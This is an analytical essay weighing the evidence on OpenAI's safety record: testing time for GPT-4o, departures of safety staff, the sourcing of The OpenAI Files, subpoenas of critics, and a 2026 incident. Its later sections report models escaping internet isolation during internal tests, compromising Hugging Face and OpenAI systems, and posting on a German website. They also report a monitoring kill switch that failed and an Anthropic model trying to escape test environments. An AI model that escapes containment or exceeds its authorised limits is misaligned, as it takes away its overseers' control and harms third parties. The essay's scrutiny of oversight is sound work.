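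The card gives GPT-4o an overall rating of medium, the highest the framework allowed for release. The model scored low in three of the four categories and medium only for persuasion, where OpenAI called the result borderline. So the staff who had expected it to pass were right. But a pass is weak evidence that the testing was good enough, because hurried tests are more likely to miss a danger and would then produce the same scorecard.

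The card also describes adversarial testing by more than 100 outside people, who worked on successive versions of the model from early March to late June 2024. Critics who say that OpenAI tested GPT-4o for a week are therefore wrong, but the testing meant to catch catastrophic risks did take a single week, and the card does not appear to give dates for it. Some of the outside testing continued after the launch, which fits Held's statement about features the company had held back.

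OpenAI published its next major system card, for o1, on the day of the launch. But METR had less than a week with the version of o1 that OpenAI was about to release. METR was an outside tester, so this does not show that OpenAI broke Held's promise of more time, but testing was clearly still under time pressure.

Both sides agree that OpenAI compressed the tests, and it probably did so to meet a launch date. But there is no good evidence that it left planned tests unfinished. The preparedness representative said his team had completed them, and none of the critics named one that it skipped. Whether a week was too short is a judgement, because the Preparedness Framework set no minimum testing time and OpenAI had no earlier launch under the same rules for comparison.

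The test plan from April would show how much time the team had wanted for testing. Timestamps would show when the final model arrived, when the advisory group received the results and when the leaders approved the launch. If the approval came within hours of the results, the review was probably a formality, however good the tests were.

### Counting the departures

Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) reports Kokotajlo's estimate, made that August, that nearly half of the OpenAI staff who had worked on the long-term risks of AI had left. He had resigned in April, so he relied on other people for most of what happened after that. Departures are easy to check against public announcements, but his fraction is harder to check because it also depends on whom he counted as working on long-term risk, and OpenAI does not publish a list of those staff.

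Kahn's count from May is firmer. It includes Sutskever, Leike and at least six other AI safety researchers from different teams, all of whom left OpenAI within a few months. Transformer's list of eight people, compiled the same week, covers largely the same departures, so adding the two together would count most of them twice. Schulman, Campbell and then Robinson left later, as did the three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026.

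Not all of these people resigned in protest. The company fired Aschenbrenner, and Schulman said his move to Anthropic had nothing to do with a lack of support for alignment research.

| Team | What OpenAI did | What happened to the staff |
|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Dissolved it in May 2024 | The company told the remaining members, about 25 people, that it was reassigning them |
| AGI Readiness | Dissolved it in 2024 | About half left the company, according to Campbell's testimony |
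| Preparedness | Dissolved it in August 2026, according to the Financial Times; OpenAI denies this | Unclear |

According to Tech Brew's summary of the New Yorker investigation, OpenAI has closed most of its safety teams. The public record confirms two closures, and a third is disputed. Checking "most" also requires the total number of safety teams that have existed, which the summary does not give. The Post counted two safety teams created in the year to July 2024, alongside an older division that dealt with harms such as racial bias and misinformation.

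### OpenAI's defence, and what a headcount leaves out

OpenAI does not deny dissolving the Superalignment team, but says the work continued elsewhere. Goldman (2024), citing Bloomberg, reported that the company would fold the team into its broader research. Altman and Brockman replied to Leike the same week, thanking him and describing a different approach, with more testing of models in development and less theoretical work on future ones. They wrote that "empirical understanding can help inform the way forward."

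That position is coherent, and a company that held it would have a good reason to break up a team devoted to long-term research. But a company that wanted the chips for products would say the same thing. The reassigned researchers' later work can help distinguish the two explanations. If OpenAI had only changed its method, most of them should still have been doing safety work a year later.

The evidence since then is mixed. In February 2026 OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic as head of preparedness, and Altman said the appointment would let him "sleep better tonight", according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. Hiring from a rival known for safety is some evidence that OpenAI takes the work seriously, but one hire doesn't show that its safety teams are adequately staffed. OpenAI declined to tell TechCrunch about its current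 approach to aligning AGI. When The New Yorker asked to interview researchers working on existential safety, a company representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing."

The remark is damaging but cannot be literally true, because Korbak and Balesni worked on safety and alignment at OpenAI until the company dismissed them six months after the article appeared. The representative may not have recognised the phrase "existential safety", or may not have known the research staff well. The reply is better evidence about OpenAI's public relations, in which the subject figured little, than about its research.

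Even an exact headcount would not show how much safety work OpenAI does. If a team of 25 broke up, with 20 members continuing the work in other groups and five leaving, critics could report that the company disbanded a team of 25, and the company could report that it kept 80% of them. Neither figure would measure the loss of safety work, because the 20 might now spend half their time on products. A company that replaces everyone who leaves can also still lose the knowledge of how its tests worked.

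The seniority of the people who leave also matters. Kahn's sources thought the team lost its budget because Sutskever left, which a count of departures would not show. A smaller group with plenty of chips and the power to delay a launch may also protect the public better than a larger group that has neither.

It is well established that OpenAI lost several of its most senior safety researchers in 2024 and dissolved two teams. One former employee's estimate that nearly half of the safety staff left is plausible for a small group, but no public document confirms it. It is reasonable to suspect that the company did less safety work as a result, and the suspicion is strongest for the long-term research that the Superalignment team had done.

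A July 2023 list of the staff doing that research would supply the missing denominator for Kokotajlo's fraction. A list of the same people a year later, with each person's new job and the share of their time still spent on safety, would show whether OpenAI moved their safety work with them when it reassigned them.

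## Counting independent sources in The OpenAI Files

*The OpenAI Files*, a dossier that the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project published on 18 June 2025, cites more than 200 sources. This makes double counting much harder to avoid than with two short lists of departures, where it is already a risk.

### What the compilers collected

Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, had been collecting public information about OpenAI for about a year, according to *The 'OpenAI Files' will help you understand how Sam Altman's company works* in The Verge. The resulting website has more than 50 pages and 10,000 words. It draws on corporate disclosures, legal complaints, open letters, social media posts and press reports.

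The journalist Dmitriy Filonov, in *The OpenAI Files*, a summary that borrows the dossier's name, lists the findings in each of its four areas:

- **Restructuring.** OpenAI planned to remove its cap on investors' returns, once set at 100 times their money, and to weaken the nonprofit's power over the company.
- **The chief executive's integrity.** Senior managers at Altman's first start-up twice asked its board to remove him, and at OpenAI he misled the directors.
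- **Transparency and safety.** OpenAI threatened departing staff over criticism, shortened its safety tests to meet release dates, and had a culture of recklessness and secrecy.
- **Conflicts of interest.** Some directors had invested in companies that profit from partnerships with OpenAI.

Only the third area is directly about how OpenAI handles safety, and none of its three findings concerns the theft of models. One finding is about cuts to safety tests, which Filonov's English text calls "security testing". That text appears to be a translation from Russian, which uses one word for both safety and security.

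The compilers wanted to change the company as well as document it. On the front page of *The OpenAI Files* (2025), they write that OpenAI "still has a narrow window to reclaim its mission", and they propose reforms to its governance, leadership and the way it shares profits.

Very little of the material in The OpenAI Files was new. Nolan (2025) wrote in *New 'OpenAI Files' report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* that media outlets had already published much of it, and the compilers call the concerns "publicly documented". They added charts and their own best guess at OpenAI's corporate structure.

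The figure of 200 is therefore a count of items, not witnesses. The compilers' descriptions of the testimony also differ. Their front page refers to "dozens of reports from former employees", while in the press release the Tech Oversight Project refers to testimonies from "dozens of ex-employees". The first description could fit far fewer people than the second, since eight people who gave three interviews each would produce 24 reports.

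### From citations to origins

The origin of a claim is the document or person that first brought it to the public. A newspaper that repeats another newspaper's story adds a citation but no origin. To count the origins behind a finding, a reader can:

1. Write the finding as one sentence about a particular event, because "OpenAI rushes its tests" could refer to several launches.
2. Follow each citation back until it reaches a document or someone who was there.
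3. Note whether that origin is a document, a named witness or an unnamed one.
4. Merge origins whose errors could have a common cause, such as the same colleague, memo or reporter.
5. Compare the original wording with the compilers' version.

The finding about exit agreements is the best supported. The front page cites Vox, whose reporter had read the agreement, and Whistleblower Network News reports that Kokotajlo publicly confirmed the threat to equity. The agreement is strong evidence regardless of why it was leaked.

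The finding about testing has more citations, but they trace back to fewer original sources. Coverage of testing for the GPT-4o launch includes the Washington Post's story, an apparent reprint in the Sun Journal, a summary in The Decoder and another in the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week*. All of it comes from the Post's reporting, which relied on four unnamed sources for the tests.

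In 2025 the Financial Times also reported shorter testing, which gives the broader claim a second origin. However, the Post and the Financial Times both kept their sources anonymous, so the same person could have spoken to both. Windows Central puts the two reports side by side and adds that testers had up to six months with GPT-4. Comparing six months with one week is unfair to OpenAI, since outside testers had worked on versions of GPT-4o for about two months before its launch. But Windows Central also cites an unnamed person who said testers found dangerous capabilities in GPT-4 two months into testing. If that is right, a week could be too short to find some dangers.

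The third finding, a "culture of recklessness and secrecy", takes its wording from Roose's New York Times article. NYU Stern's *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* reproduces the article's opening, which describes "what they say is a culture of recklessness and secrecy". "They" were a group that included nine current and former OpenAI employees. The compilers dropped "what they say is" when they used the phrase as a heading, and so presented the group's opinion as fact.

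The group overlapped with the signatories of the right-to-warn letter, which came out on the same day as the article, so the two should count as one source. Warren and Trahan also cite the article in the first footnote of their letter to Altman, but their citation adds no evidence. "Secrecy" partly refers to the exit agreements, so this finding overlaps with the one about those agreements.

| Finding | Citations | Origins | Type of origin |
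|---|---|---|---|
| Exit agreements put equity at risk | Vox, Pixel Envy, Whistleblower Network News | The agreement; Kokotajlo | Document; named witness |
| GPT-4o's catastrophic-risk tests took one week | Washington Post, Sun Journal, The Decoder, Washington Examiner | The Post's four sources | Unnamed witnesses, who disagreed about whether a week was enough |
| A culture of recklessness and secrecy | New York Times, NYU Stern, Warren and Trahan | The group behind the article and the letter | Named and unnamed witnesses, giving a judgement |

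These ten citations lead back to four origins, and Kokotajlo is part of two of them.

### Several voices from one reporter

The front page has a feature called "Voices from Inside OpenAI", which quotes Murati, Leike and Sutskever once each. Leike's quotation comes from his own posts. The other two come from one article in The Atlantic by Karen Hao, and Nolan reports that the harshest remarks by Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, another former OpenAI executive, come from Hao's book *Empire of AI*. The reader therefore relies on one journalist for these remarks by four critics. Hao may have reported them all accurately, but if she misjudged a source or misheard a phrase, the reader has no second version to compare.

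The OpenAI Files also obscures when people spoke. It dates Murati's remark that she did not "feel comfortable about Sam leading us to AGI" to 15 May 2025, when Hao's article was published and Murati already had her own AI company. Nolan reports that she said it to staff in 2023, while she still worked at OpenAI. The later date makes the evidence look weaker than it was.

Murati's and Sutskever's sworn testimony at the Musk trial does not depend on Hao, so it has since become better evidence than these quotations.

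Small mistakes shared by two accounts can help a reader detect copying. The front page dates Leike's departure to "early 2024", though he resigned in mid-May, and Nolan gives the same loose date. The match is weak evidence on its own, but it is a reason to suspect that one writer used the other's work, or that both used a third source.

A claim can also look newer than it is. Filonov's list of Altman's alleged lies to the board includes a statement that lawyers had approved exceptions to the safety process. This closely resembles the GPT-4 Turbo accusation, which the New Yorker published in April 2026, ten months after the dossier. The magazine's version counts as a new source only if its reporters got it from a person or document that the earlier accounts had not used.

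Johnston has become a regular source for the press. Nolan (2026) quotes him as a watchdog in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*. His comments in later articles do not corroborate the dossier, because he helped write it.

### Who compiled it, and who paid

Both groups campaign against the companies they study. Johnston told potential donors on Manifund, a funding site, that his group had co-led a petition against OpenAI. He wrote that campaigns need a "critical mass before companies take the reputational threat seriously". The Tech Oversight Project advertises "aggressive media tactics" on its *About Us* page. People with these aims will look harder for damaging material than for reassuring material, but they have less reason to invent a citation, since anyone can follow the link.

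In the same appeal, Johnston admitted that the group did not have a "strong track record" of changing what companies do, and that its work might turn staff at AI companies against safety concerns.

*The OpenAI Files* states that it received no money, direction or help from Musk, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Microsoft or any other competitor of OpenAI. Johnston's group, The Midas Project, says on its donation page that it also refuses direct corporate contributions from the industries it monitors and gifts from their leaders. Johnston wrote that the group had started with less than $25,000. Its money came mostly from individuals, and its largest institutional grant was $31,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

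The Tech Oversight Project says that all of its funding comes from philanthropic organisations, including Omidyar Network and Economic Security Project Action. Omidyar Network's published grant list confirms a $150,000 grant to the Tech Oversight Project in December 2023. The list also includes a $400,000 grant to Economic Security Project Action, approved three days earlier, so the two funders are not fully separate either.

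Nothing here suggests that a competitor paid for the dossier, but most of this evidence comes from the groups themselves, and their independence statement would not cover a foundation whose donors own shares in a competitor. More detailed accounts could change how suspicious a reader should be of the compilers' selection, but not the text of the exit agreement.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

On the evening of 19 August 2025, two months after the dossier appeared, a man came to Johnston's home with a subpoena that OpenAI had issued as part of its defence against Musk's lawsuit. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) describes the visit and notes that Johnston was the Midas Project's only employee.

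At least seven nonprofits received subpoenas from OpenAI, according to Particle's *OpenAI's Subpoenas Draw Backlash From Nonprofits in Musk Lawsuit*. Reporters who read some of the subpoenas found requests for information about donors and for all communications that mentioned Musk, Meta or its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Six of the groups had no part in the lawsuit, and the seventh had only filed a supporting brief.

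*OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reported that Kwon played down the subpoenas as routine fact-finding. He said the company wanted to know whether its newly active critics had coordinated with Musk, and who funded them. According to The Decoder, he pointed out that Encode, an AI safety nonprofit, had taken Musk's side early in the case, and that delivery by a sheriff's deputy is standard procedure. OpenAI already believed that Musk was running a campaign against it. On its website, it refers to evidence that he coordinated with Zuckerberg, which would explain why the requests covered Meta.

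The recipients saw the subpoenas as an attempt to intimidate them. In an account that appears in Zvi's *OpenAI #15*, Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said OpenAI had asked for his private communications about SB 53, the California bill that added whistleblower protections. Johnston told an interviewer, in remarks that Futurism published, that the company wanted to know "every former employee we had spoken to and what we said to them". He has also said that insurers later turned his group down because of news coverage of the subpoena.

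Kwon's explanation is reasonable for the questions about money. The dossier attacked the same restructuring that Musk was suing to stop, and a company that suspects hidden coordination will naturally question groups with no open connection to the case. But the explanation does not justify demanding lobbying messages about a state bill, or the names of former employees, whose conversations with a watchdog would reveal little about who funded it. The wording of the Midas subpoena would show whether Johnston described it fairly. OpenAI does not appear to have published any evidence that Musk or a competitor paid for the dossier.

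Whatever its purpose, a demand like the one Johnston describes gives former employees a reason not to talk to watchdogs. This risk was small for The OpenAI Files because it relied mostly on published material.

Some of the press coverage also raises a funding question. Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* reported on a fellowship, funded by AI critics, that placed early-career reporters at outlets including NBC News and The Verge's parent company. OpenAI had complained about an October NBC article, apparently its report on the subpoenas. Semafor also reported that the fellows have complete editorial independence. The recipients have the subpoenas, so the number issued doesn't depend on a reporter's sympathies.

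### What the compilers left out

None of the insiders quoted on the front page defends OpenAI's safety work. Schulman's statement that the company's leaders were committed to alignment research had been public for ten months when the site launched, and could easily have been included alongside Leike's.

The front page also omits two OpenAI documents that a fair assessment would include. OpenAI (2024) published its policy on raising concerns that October, and the policy lists AI safety among the subjects staff can report. In its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), published two months before the dossier, OpenAI described outside testing of its models by Apollo Research and METR. Both are the company's own account, and neither disproves a finding. The policy also defines a safety concern as a violation of laws, regulations or company policies, which leaves out dangers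 that break no rule, a gap the right-to-warn signatories had complained about. OpenAI later expanded the policy. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI, a group that presses AI companies to publish such policies, called the new version the most comprehensive among frontier companies.

The dossier also covers only one company, a limitation noted in the newsletter article *'OpenAI Files' Push for Accountability in the Race to AGI*. Without the same research on Google DeepMind, Anthropic or xAI, a reader cannot tell whether OpenAI's practice was unusually poor or typical of the industry.

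The OpenAI Files covers events only up to June 2025. When OpenAI completed its restructuring that October, it agreed to require its directors to consider only the mission when making safety and security decisions. Not For Private Gain (2026), which had campaigned against the restructuring, calls this the most important concession OpenAI made. But according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, all but one of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board, so the conflicts of interest described in the dossier remain a concern.

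### What a compilation can add

The OpenAI Files contains almost no new evidence, but it is useful because it puts statements from different years next to each other. The front page pairs a 2019 announcement, in which OpenAI called itself "committed — legally and personally — to our mission", with its December 2024 plan for a company that must balance the mission against shareholders' interests. Readers can see the change without insider testimony. The page labels the 2024 plan "Now", although OpenAI had dropped part of it in May 2025, when it decided that the nonprofit would keep control. The comparison still holds because the company still intended to become a public benefit corporation.

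Side-by-side quotations can also suggest a contradiction where there may be none. The OpenAI Files sets Altman's statement that he had no financial interest in OpenAI against his investments in companies that work with it, such as Retro Biosciences. Someone can own no shares in a company and still profit from its growth, so his statement could have been literally true but left out something that the directors and the public needed to know.

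The dossier is probably most useful as a list of things to check. Filonov relays that OpenAI had not announced any director's recusal from decisions about the restructuring. Board minutes would show whether anyone stepped aside privately. The directors' financial disclosures would test the claim about their investments.

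## Whether testimony from 2024 still describes the company

Most well-known claims about OpenAI concern events between 2022 and the spring of 2024. The company has since changed its legal structure and rewritten its safety rules, and much of its staff is new. When David Robinson resigned in the autumn of 2026 after three and a half years, he was, by his own account, one of its longest-serving employees.

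Testimony from 2024 can be accurate about that year without describing OpenAI today. For example, OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks took one week, but that alone doesn't show that the company still tests its models that quickly. Readers often assume, without noticing, that OpenAI still does what it did in 2024. To decide whether that assumption is justified, they need to know what caused the conduct and whether the cause is still there.

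### Faults, policies and incentives

OpenAI may have fixed the flaws in access controls that Saunders described, perhaps soon after he left. Its remark that similar claims in the Gladstone report "appear outdated" could therefore be accurate even if all of those claims were once true.

A policy stays in force until the company withdraws it, and outsiders can often see when that happens. OpenAI stopped threatening departing employees' equity in May 2024, so a critic who still describes the threat in the present tense is wrong.

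An incentive usually lasts longer than a policy, because it comes from the company's situation and no manager can simply repeal it. Saunders blamed speed for OpenAI's lack of rigor, and Toner blamed money for its fragile guardrails. By the time of the Musk trial, investors valued the company about ten times as highly as in late 2023, so the financial pressure has probably grown.

According to the former researcher in the Gladstone report, OpenAI left known flaws open for months. Fixing them would have ended that danger, but it would not have changed the reluctance to slow researchers down that Saunders described. That reluctance could leave later flaws open too.

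| Claim about 2022 to 2024 | Main cause | What has happened since | Safe in the present tense? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI tied equity to silence | Policy | OpenAI dropped it in May 2024 | No |
| Staff could bypass access controls | Fault, perhaps prolonged by an incentive | OpenAI has described stricter controls | Unknown |
| GPT-4o's tests for catastrophic risks took one week | Pressure to meet a launch date | OpenAI promised more time, but METR had less than a week with o1-preview | Only with newer evidence |
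| The Superalignment team lacked computing power | Budget decisions | The team no longer exists | No, though its subject may still lack resources |
| Newer directors lacked safety experience | Appointments | A safety researcher has joined the board | Only in part |
| Altman was not candid with the board | One person's conduct | He still runs the company, under mostly different directors | Unknown |

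Testimony can become outdated within months. Campbell made her claim about directors to the jury in spring 2026, and by October Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, had joined the board, according to the Israeli newspaper Globes. Campbell may have been right about the earlier appointments, but her claim no longer fits the whole board.

### OpenAI's changes, and what outsiders can check

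| Date | Change | What an outsider can verify | What an outsider has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | OpenAI drops non-disparagement terms | Former staff hold the messages releasing them | Who fell under the exception for mutual agreements |
| May 2024, independent from September | Safety and Security Committee | Its members and formal powers | How it has used those powers |
| October 2024 | Published policy on raising concerns | The text | What happens to people who use it |
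| April 2025 | Revised Preparedness Framework | The text, next to the 2023 version | How staff apply it, beyond what OpenAI prints in system cards |
| October 2025 | Directors must consider only the mission in safety and security decisions | The terms of the restructuring | The directors' deliberations |
| After the October 2025 restructuring | Frontier Governance Framework | The text and OpenAI's list of changes to it | Whether staff follow it |
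| September to November 2026 | Altman promises access for outside evaluators; OpenAI signs agreements with four | The evaluators can confirm that they have access | Anything the agreements stop them from publishing |

In almost every row, an outsider can check the rule but not OpenAI's decisions under it. The Safety and Security Committee had been independent for two years when Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote to Altman in September 2026, but he still had to ask when the committee learned of that summer's security breaches and whether the company had rejected any of the committee's recommendations.

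OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company means to comply with California's frontier AI law and the EU's code of practice. Its security section is OpenAI's most useful recent answer to claims like Saunders's. It lists encryption of model weights, approval by more than one person, detailed access logs, staff screening and monitoring for unusual activity. It also cites outside audits under SOC 2 Type II and ISO 27001, two general standards for information security. An audit is better evidence than a press statement because an outside firm is answerable for it. But an auditor can approve a company's overall security system without trying to copy a model, and the public usually doesn't see the detailed findings.

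The framework also contains wide exceptions. OpenAI says it "may" consult outside experts. The rules cover released models, but they apply to internally used models only "in some cases". OpenAI describes its approach to harmful manipulation, such as influence campaigns, as exploratory and thinks that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. The 2023 Preparedness Framework required staff to score models on persuasion before launch.

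In other, stricter passages, OpenAI writes that it won't deploy a model if the remaining risk is unacceptable, and that it has sometimes treated a model as dangerous because it could not rule the danger out. The second practice requires OpenAI to have evidence that a model is safe before treating it as safe, as many of the critics wanted.

The staff who apply the rules have also changed. Gizmodo reports that in February 2026 OpenAI disbanded another team, Mission Alignment, which seems to have succeeded Superalignment. Mission Alignment's leader, Joshua Achiam, who had argued against the right-to-warn letter, became "chief futurist" and resigned that summer. Days later, news came that Johannes Heidecke, who ran the safety teams, was leaving too. Gizmodo's writer warned that he might be missing details. Saunders's and Leike's descriptions of their colleagues are now weak evidence of who does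 safety work at OpenAI.

### Robinson's case against releasing first and fixing later

Robinson's resignation essay is the most important insider testimony about the period since 2024. By his own account in Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, he led the writing of the launch safety reports, and according to Globes, he also led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework. He would therefore have known what the testing teams reported and what the company published. He had a less direct view of the company's computer security.

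A commentator in Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* notes that Robinson is not a programmer and that, by his own account, he joined OpenAI in 2023 with doubts about both AI's promoters and the people who predict catastrophe. He came to think he could not dismiss the arguments about catastrophe. People are often more believable when they have changed their minds than when the evidence has confirmed their first opinion. The commentator also suspects that anyone who works at such a company for three years absorbs some of its assumptions, which could include its view of how powerful AI will become.

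Robinson's target is "iterative deployment", OpenAI's name for releasing a system, watching for problems and improving the safeguards in response. His argument has four steps:

1. A company that learns from failures has to have failures. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’* quotes his phrase that the method "guarantees periodic failures".
2. The failures grow as the systems become more capable.
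3. If people lost control of a very capable system, they might not get a second chance.
4. AI companies should therefore work like nuclear power plants or busy airports, where backups stop one person's mistake from causing a disaster.

In a 2025 document that Zvi's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* reproduces, OpenAI defends its method of making each AI system safe by learning from the one before it, arguing that AI will progress in a continuous series of systems. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its own history in that document. According to Fortune (2025), he thought it leaned towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger.

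The disagreement is about the third step. OpenAI's method works if each new system is only slightly more dangerous than the last, because the company can then survive its mistakes and learn from them, but it fails if an irreversible mistake happens before any milder one has given warning. Neither side can prove its view from OpenAI's record, because no such mistake has happened.

Robinson confirms that OpenAI kept its approach of iterative deployment, but he disagrees with the 2024 witnesses about how well it had worked. He told NPR that it "worked well when we were dealing with chatbots" (transcribed in WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, 2026). Leike, Saunders and Kokotajlo thought OpenAI was already careless when chatbots were its main product.

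The companies had already disclosed the incidents Robinson uses as evidence, so citing him for them adds no new source. One is the July attack on Hugging Face. In another, a model in training got around limits on its internet access, and the monitoring system alerted staff but failed to stop the model automatically as it should have. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* calls this a failed "kill switch". Robinson also pointed to Anthropic, which had accidentally disabled some of its own safeguards through incorrect settings. He called the incidents "typical of the industry" (Financial Express, *‘Not nearly careful enough’*), so he does not present them as proof that OpenAI is worse than its competitors.

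His most checkable first-hand claim has had less attention. He wrote that he had not met any colleague at OpenAI with experience of keeping aircraft safe, running nuclear reactors or preventing financial collapse, according to the Romanian site CursDeGuvernare, which relays Business Insider. OpenAI could largely answer this by naming employees with such experience.

In reply, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company was strengthening security in its research and testing environments, training models to complete tasks responsibly, working more with outside evaluators and improving real-time monitoring. He also said that OpenAI pauses training or holds back models when it needs to. None of this disputes that the incidents happened. Several of the improvements respond to failures that had already happened, which is the pattern Robinson described, but holding back a model before release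 is an exception.

### The Hugging Face incident: what outsiders could examine

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models were behind an attack on Hugging Face that the press had already reported. It promised a technical report and said that the Safety and Security Committee was overseeing the review. According to the company's 26 August summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), models got around the controls that isolated them from the internet during internal cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards, and compromised Hugging Face's systems and parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

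OpenAI admitted that it had missed or failed to act on several warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). CyberScoop reported that the behaviour had emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months earlier, and that the company concluded alignment had failed as much as security had. These admissions deserve more weight than most of OpenAI's statements about safety because they are specific and embarrassing.

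OpenAI also let in three outside reviewers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research who was under contract to METR. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) write that they spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They could read internal records, so they could judge what the agents had done and why without relying on OpenAI's summary.

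The reviewers worked within limits that OpenAI had set. Greenblatt (2026) wrote in a summary that OpenAI had defined the period in scope as 7 to 13 July. Blumenthal (2026), citing The New York Times, wrote that the company had allowed the reviewers to see data from only one week. Blumenthal's account is probably too simple, because the reviewers' report gives the dates in scope as 26 June to 13 July. Even this longer period begins more than a month after the behaviour emerged.

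According to Blumenthal's letter, other researchers later found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The researchers suggested that OpenAI had known about the site by June and had cut off access to it. If so, the company's first public account left out something it already knew.

Wijk and colleagues write that, apart from the redactions they note in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. This statement doesn't cover records they never saw. A fuller investigation would also examine whether particular training runs had produced the behaviour and whether the planned fixes would work. The Decoder reported that METR thinks this could take weeks or months.

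Blumenthal asked for much of the missing information in a letter to Altman on 9 September. He requested a list of every incident in which agents had escaped containment, the websites they had used, and an explanation of what OpenAI had withheld from METR and Redwood. He set a deadline of 24 September, but the letter was not a subpoena, so OpenAI had no legal duty to answer it in full.

OpenAI's August reply to Representative Casar left out warnings that, according to the New York Times, two employees had given. If that report is right, Congress learned about the warnings from the newspaper rather than from OpenAI.

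In his letter, Blumenthal also quoted an unnamed OpenAI staffer who had told Time that "related incidents have been happening for a while". This is hearsay. The remark is consistent with OpenAI's admission that the behaviour began in May, but it gives no dates or number of cases. Blumenthal also had a stake in the question, since he was promoting a bill that would require independent audits.

### Which of the earlier warnings came true

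An accident makes earlier critics look wise, even those whose warnings had little to do with it. Readers can check for this by asking what would have counted against each warning if the summer of 2026 had gone well.

| Warning from 2024 | Could events have counted against it? | What the incident adds |
|---|---|---|
| Saunders: OpenAI resisted secure systems that slowed its researchers | Yes, if its research environment had proved well protected | Fairly good support |
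| Saunders, on what Leike meant: OpenAI was not ready for models rated high risk | Yes, if it had tested dangerous capabilities without a serious failure | Some support |
| Saunders: staff could bypass access controls and steal models | Yes, but only through records of that period | Almost nothing |
| Leike: safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | Hardly | Little, since the main model was a research prototype |
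| Kokotajlo: OpenAI was "recklessly racing" | No | Almost nothing, since it would fit any accident |

Saunders's remark about research speed has held up best. Two years after he made it, the failure happened in OpenAI's research environment. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible was an internal prototype that the company never intended to release. Pressure to keep research moving, which Saunders described, explains this better than pressure to ship a product. However, his remark concerned employees' access rather than the isolation of models, so the incident suggests that a similar attitude had lasted but does not confirm what he saw.

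Kokotajlo's remark may be right, but it was too general to be proved wrong. If nothing had happened by 2026, he could have said that OpenAI had been lucky. Financial Express reported that some critics call predictions that AI will destroy humanity unscientific for a similar reason, because nobody can verify or disprove them. The objection is fair for statements about character or forecasts without dates, but not for a claim about monitoring, which OpenAI's own logs could disprove.

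No well-known witness in 2024 appears to have described anything close to this incident. One of the three outside reviewers, who follows the subject professionally, wrote in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence that parts of it surprised her. The witnesses therefore deserve credit for identifying a weakness, but not for foreseeing the event. There were also a great many warnings, and readers remember the ones that match what happened.

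The incident is weaker evidence about OpenAI in particular because Anthropic, which Leike and Schulman left OpenAI to join, has reported failures of its own. Its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape a test environment in 1.5% of runs, according to Asianet Newsable. If a competitor known for caution has similar problems, carelessness at OpenAI can explain only part of the incident. The models' unusual hacking ability and pressure across the industry probably contributed too.

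### Pauses and a withheld model

OpenAI has also done things that its critics in 2024 gave little reason to expect. After the incident, it paused part of its reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful results) for two weeks in August, and it announced a broader pause in September. The Wall Street Journal then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

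These decisions are better evidence than promises because they delayed the company's work and probably cost it money. They count against the claim that OpenAI always puts speed first. The two training pauses followed failures, so they are compatible with Robinson's argument. The withheld model is harder for him to explain, since OpenAI apparently found the problem in testing and acted before releasing it. Outsiders can confirm that the model is not on sale but not that training stopped, and the reason for withholding the model comes from unnamed sources.

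OpenAI's record within a single month is mixed. According to Blumenthal's letter, it launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September while acknowledging that the model was "less monitorable" than earlier ones. Disclosing that weakness was good practice, but OpenAI chose to release the model just after failing to notice what its agents were doing.

OpenAI was also more open than in 2023, when it kept a break-in to its messaging system out of the news for over a year. This time it disclosed its role and published a technical report within about five weeks. It may have had little choice, because Hugging Face was a victim outside its control and California now requires developers to report serious incidents. The German website is a better test of OpenAI's willingness to disclose, because no known victim could have announced it. The public learned about that case from outside researchers.

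### Ways of checking that do not need a witness

People shouldn't have to judge whether OpenAI is careful by weighing one employee's resignation essay against one spokesperson's reply. Records can settle many questions about its practices, but what they show depends on how someone obtains them.

| Way of checking | What it can reveal | What it tends to miss | Nearest example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log access for reviewers | What models did, and which accounts opened which files | Anything outside the agreed scope; managers' reasons | METR and Redwood at OpenAI |
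| Audits required by law | Whether controls work as the company describes, checked repeatedly | Dangers that the audit standard leaves out; past conduct | Blumenthal's proposed law |
| Court disclosure | Old messages and memos, and sworn explanations of them | Subjects that do not matter to the dispute | *Musk v. Altman* |
| Regulators' information requests | Internal documents and unpublished incident reports | The public may never see the answers | The EU's AI Office |

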